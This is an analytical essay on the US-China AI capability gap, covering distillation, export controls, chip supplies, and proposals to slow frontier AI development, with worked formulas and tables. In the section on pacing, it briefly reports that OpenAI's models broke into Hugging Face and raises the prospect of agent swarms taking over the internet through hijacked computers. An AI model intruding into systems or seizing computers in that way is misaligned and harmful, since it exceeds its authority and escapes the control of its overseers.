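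Chinese companies publish a lot of their research, which partly makes up for their divided supply of chips. If Moonshot uses computing power to test a new kind of attention and publishes the result, DeepSeek and Zhipu don't need to repeat the work. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how another developer benefited from Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing an older method with it raised scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 5 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

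American companies benefit as well. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. But the leading American laboratories keep most of their best methods secret, so they can learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese laboratories can learn from theirs. Open publication therefore helps Chinese companies catch up mainly by letting them learn from each other.

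A company can use published methods only if it has people who can understand and improve them. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. These figures don't measure how many of the researchers work on frontier models or how good they are. China's large number of researchers helps explain why it can follow so closely when most countries can't, but it can't explain a change in the gap within a few months, because training researchers takes years.

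### Foreign chips

Chinese companies do much of their work on American-designed chips, which they buy legally, rent in other countries, or obtain through smuggling. By ChinaTalk's estimates, about two-thirds of the computing power available to them comes from chips made outside China.

Lawfare reports that DeepSeek first tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model significantly. DeepSeek uses Huawei chips to answer users' requests. Moonshot also has Nvidia hardware and ran some of K3's tests on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, though this doesn't show which chips it used for training.

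Foreign chips and efficient design reinforce each other. A more efficient model gets more out of a limited supply of chips, and better chips let a laboratory test more ideas for making models efficient. Anthropic says that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, because a company still has to train its own model on the outputs it collects.

### Progress without American models

The distinction tilmanr and Schaeffer draw between home-grown and US-derived capability is useful, but the second category needs dividing. Closing off American models would stop their outputs from reaching Chinese laboratories, but the laboratories would keep the chips they already have, the research they have read, and their knowledge of what American products can do.

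A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose both countries' models are improving at the same rate, and a share q of Chinese progress depends on access to American models. If that access ended and nothing replaced it, Chinese progress would slow by q, and the backward-looking gap would grow by 12 × q months a year. Starting from a gap of four months:

| Share of progress that depends on American models | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
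|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 25% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 16 months |

Even at 50%, Chinese models would keep improving at half the American pace. The effect would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because Chinese companies could replace some of what they lost. They could pay people to write and grade answers, or learn from American open-weight models, whose full output probabilities anyone can calculate. They could also use their own models as teachers and graders, as DeepSeek already does.

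Nobody has published a good estimate of q. scaling01 is confident only that it is above zero. The companies could measure it by training the same model twice, once with American outputs and once without, but they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders can count active parameters, measure cache sizes and estimate chip supplies, and Anthropic can count exchanges, but they have no comparable measure of the follower's advantage. They also can't add the causes together, because an answer from Claude helps a laboratory more if it also has good researchers and plenty of chips.

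In October 2026 Anthropic reported early results showing that its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This offers a partial test of whether Chinese progress depended on distillation from Claude. If it did, progress should slow once the companies have used up the data they already collected. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month, too early to show the effect.

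American limits on overseas computing power complicate this test. They began to affect Chinese companies at about the same time, so a slowdown could have either cause. Losing computing power should lead to later releases, smaller training runs and weaker results in most subjects, whereas losing Claude's answers should mainly hurt coding and tool use, the skills the campaigns targeted, and affect general knowledge much less. The delay of GLM-5.5 looks more like the result of a computing shortage, which is the reason the person familiar with Z.ai's plans gave, but one late model is too little evidence to tell the two causes apart.

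## What follows for export controls and for slowing AI development?

Opponents of export controls cite rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and supporters cite it as a reason to tighten them. Some argue that it leaves the United States no time to slow AI development, while others reply that American companies are far enough ahead to do so. As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that the controls have greatly reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies without stopping their progress. American companies could probably delay their own progress by a few months and keep their lead, but not by a year or more unless China slowed too.

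### The export rules in December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best AI chip Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, and that they need a licence for it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the older H100, so at 8-bit precision it is about twice as fast as Huawei's newest chip.

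Until November, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The new rule also abolishes a Biden-era global licensing rule, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

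The rule's effect depends largely on how officials apply it. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that it gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The administration is divided on chip sales. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that Lutnick's department issued, and Bessent had challenged Lutnick in a meeting earlier that month.

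If the rule cut Chinese companies off from all the chips they use in other countries, a rough calculation suggests that Chinese AI research would slow by about 20%, adding around 2.4 months to the gap each year. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips provide about 1 million of the companies' 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so losing them would leave 64% of the total. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes AI research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The effect on China as a whole may be smaller, since officials may grant licences and companies may find other suppliers. But a company that rents most of its chips abroad would lose far more than 20% of its speed.

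### The case that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies and their government to develop alternatives. In this view, every chip that Nvidia can't sell in China becomes a sale for Huawei, which spends the money on developing better chips. China then ends up with its own chip industry, and the United States loses revenue and the influence it has while Chinese developers depend on American hardware and software.

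When CNBC asked Altman about export controls in August 2025, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought the government might restrict the wrong thing, and that Chinese companies might build their own chip factories or find other ways around the rules.

The evidence partly supports both men. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, July 2026) reported that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the controls began, and that the lead had since seemingly shrunk to weeks. That estimate was too short, since Kimi K3 was about four months behind, but the gap had certainly narrowed while the controls were in force. Altman was also right about workarounds. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely provide just over half of Chinese computing power.

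A shortage of memory and manufacturing equipment, which separate controls restrict, is holding Huawei back. This weakens Huang's argument, which assumes that Chinese chipmakers mainly lacked customers. Extra sales help Huawei only to the extent that it can use the money to make more chips.

The argument also assumes that Chinese companies would go back to American chips if Washington let them. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington allows, selling them more advanced American chips may not restore their dependence on Nvidia. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but it is an argument against having imposed the controls in 2022. Lifting them now wouldn't necessarily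 make Beijing willing to rely on those suppliers again.

Huang also had a commercial interest in selling to China. He resigned in November 2026 after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of chips to China. None of this shows that his economic argument is wrong.

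### The case for tightening them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and thought the country leading then would gain an exceptional military and economic advantage. They thought chips would be the hardest thing for China to replace as it tried to catch up.

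After DeepSeek released R1 later that month, Amodei argued that efficient Chinese models made the controls more important, because a laboratory that gets more out of each chip gains most when it has a lot of chips. He saw DeepSeek's success with few chips as a warning of what Chinese researchers could do with many.

Anthropic later described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on computing power, disrupted distillation and adopted AI faster. In the other, China competes near the frontier because Washington relaxed the controls or failed to build on its lead. These scenarios illustrate Anthropic's opinion but are not evidence for it. Altman's phrase "near the frontier", which he used in February 2026 after more than three years of controls, describes something close to the second scenario. Anthropic can answer that the controls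 had large gaps, including the overseas data centres that Washington has only just begun to restrict.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome as well. It competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls. Its rapid progress shows that the controls didn't stop it, but not how much faster it would have progressed with unlimited chips. The lasting American lead doesn't show that the controls work either, because American companies also have more money. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, an average of about $18 billion a year. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to infrastructure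 by 2030.

Huawei's output over the next two years will be a good test of Huang's argument. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory alone. If it produces 10%, money and government support will have overcome the bottlenecks much faster than supporters of the controls expected.

The November rule offers a test of Amodei's view of the controls. If they matter as much as he thinks, companies that rented foreign chips, such as Moonshot, should slow down more than those that use Chinese ones, such as Meituan. This comparison is more informative than the gap between the two countries, which could also grow because American companies have made distillation harder. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month gap to the controls, the barriers to distillation and the state of China's own chips, so even a gap of that size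 wouldn't show which mattered most.

The evidence so far favours Amodei's view for the next two or three years, because China can't yet replace the chips it is losing. The evidence is much less clear about the 2030s, when a Chinese chip industry protected by the controls might have grown enough to compete, which would support Huang's view.

### Why China complicates a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September 2026 that AI companies improve their models more slowly, which he called "pacing". Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Second, after OpenAI's models broke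 into Hugging Face, he worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers. Current models are capable enough to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

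The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would use the time to overtake the United States. This holds only if Chinese companies are close enough to catch up before the slowdown has done much good, and keep advancing while American ones slow down. Losing the lead must also be worse than the dangers the slowdown would reduce. Altman's remark seems to support the objection, because a rival that is moving fast and already near the frontier would need little time to catch up.

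President Trump made a version of this argument in September. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. Even Amodei accepts part of the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

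### How long a lead would last

If American companies are six months ahead and stop improving their models, Chinese companies will catch up in six months at the Americans' former pace, or in 12 months at half that pace.

Six months is longer than the three to five months estimated for early December, but it isn't unreasonable. In a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), another forum user gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, an ECI of 162. By that user's reading of Epoch's data, an American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April, six months earlier.

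The example becomes more realistic if American companies slow down instead of stopping, and if Chinese progress depends partly on theirs. Let L be the lead in months, p the American speed as a share of its former level, and q the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models. If China was previously moving as fast as the United States, it now moves at 1 − q + q × p. The lead shrinks at the difference between the two speeds, which simplifies to (1 − q) × (1 − p), so the time until it disappears is:

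T = L / ((1 − q) × (1 − p))

The table shows the result for a six-month lead.

| American speed | No dependence (q = 0) | One-quarter (q = 25%) | One-half (q = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 32 months | 48 months |

A gentle slowdown can last much longer than a full stop before the lead disappears, but it delays American progress by the same total amount. With no dependence, a six-month stop delays progress by six months, and so does a year at half speed, which produces six months of progress. The total delay before the lead disappears is L / (1 − q), however sharply American companies slow down.

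With a four-month lead, the delay would be four months if Chinese progress were fully independent of new American models, and eight months if half of it depended on them. A one-year delay, the minimum Amodei wants, would require two-thirds of Chinese progress to depend on those models, and a two-year delay would require five-sixths. Even two-thirds seems high, given how much Chinese companies have achieved with their own designs.

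This is why Amodei's support for export controls fits with his wish to slow down. A delay of a year or two would use up a lead of a few months, so he needs China to slow down as well, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to.

### What the gap would be during a slowdown

tilmanr and Schaeffer think that policymakers should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down, not how large it is now. They want American companies to slow down together even if Washington can't reach a deal with Beijing. The capability that China gets from the United States includes smuggled chips and distillation, but also training environments that Chinese companies buy, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models in research. The authors consider distillation the most promising target, because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

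A slowdown wouldn't cut off these sources at once, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up with them. The formula leaves this out, so it makes the first few months of a slowdown look safer than they are. Stopping distillation would help even if American companies didn't slow down, and if they did, it would help them keep more of their lead.

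The formula also leaves out computing power, which is Parrack's main reason for thinking that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, higher than the seven to one implied by Epoch's figures. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. If the two had equally good models, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety work or for customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its rival, or 57% of its own total, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and pull ahead again.

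On this view, losing a lead of a few months matters less than losing the advantage in chips, because a country with more chips can regain the lead. Parrack discusses the objection that this argument is weaker if China pools its computing power and the United States doesn't. If the leading Chinese laboratory has less than 29% of the country's computing power, a single national project would have more computing power than the leading American laboratory. Pooling would be hard to organise, but China could do it faster than it could build enough chips to match the United States' total.

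Parrack's argument also depends on export controls, since the advantage in chips won't last if the controls fail. So someone who agrees with Huang that the controls are failing should worry more about slowing down than someone who agrees with Amodei.

Theft could end an American lead at once. Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on course to protect themselves against a state. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July. If China can steal the best model, faster work by American companies mainly gives it a better model to steal. This is a good reason to improve security before building much stronger models, but it supports a slowdown only if companies use the extra time to improve security.

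Working at full speed can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, so slowing down could set developers back less than the formula implies.

However, the formula assumes that each country progresses at a constant speed. If AI is speeding up AI research, a Chinese laboratory that reached the level of today's best American models would get the same help and could progress faster. American companies would then have less time than the table shows.

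### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement could remove the problem, because American companies wouldn't lose ground if Chinese ones slowed down too. The two governments talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026, but they haven't agreed to slow it down.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese one to AI. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly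 dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

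Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said once that this covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered "major military actions", which would be much narrower. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

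These agreements could make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. They also show that the governments can discuss AI safety while fighting over chips. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

A deal on the pace of AI development would be harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept terms that keep it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". The controls give China a reason to negotiate only if agreeing would get it something, such as more chips. Controls that Washington will never relax may still slow China down, but they are of little use in bargaining.

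Each side would also need to know whether the other was cheating. If both countries paused and one secretly continued at full speed, it would gain a month on the other for every month it escaped detection. With a four-month lead, the United States could discover Chinese cheating after three months and still be ahead. China would have no such margin if American companies cheated, so it has at least as much reason to demand inspections.

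Amodei proposes inspection by independent evaluators placed inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. Anthropic has started doing this, but neither government has said that it would let evaluators from the other country into its laboratories. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods that a country could use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. The post also cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, so an American government that wanted a deal would have some public support.

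### Is it a race?

Some critics think it is misleading to call AI development a race. A race has a finish line, and the one usually proposed for AI is a superintelligence that could cripple an enemy's military command or improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. One reason a Lowy Institute article gives for doubting such a decisive advantage is that Chinese companies are behind "but not by years" and keep pursuing the leaders. If they stay that close, the first country to reach a new level would have only a short time to exploit it.

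If the AI race has no finish line, the United States could recover from losing its lead for a few months. That would greatly weaken the objection that slowing down would let China get ahead. It would also weaken Amodei's case for export controls, which relies on the lead being unusually valuable at a particular moment.

Supporters of the race comparison can reply that recursive self-improvement could make even a small lead decisive. If research became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of progress at the old speed. Whoever is ahead could also use a temporary lead to do serious harm, for example by hacking, even if the lead weren't decisive. These are good reasons to care who is ahead, but hurrying is more dangerous when research moves that fast, and winning is worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built. Amodei thinks that with the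 right choices the risks can be very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

For now, American companies' closest rivals are each other. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Abu Baker therefore thinks a short slowdown, such as a month, requires an agreement among those three companies but not with China. By the estimates above, this is correct. However, some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and Amodei says they would need government support.

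Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies set their own pace, since Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Amodei's second essay partly addresses this objection by proposing legislation that would require testing and impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
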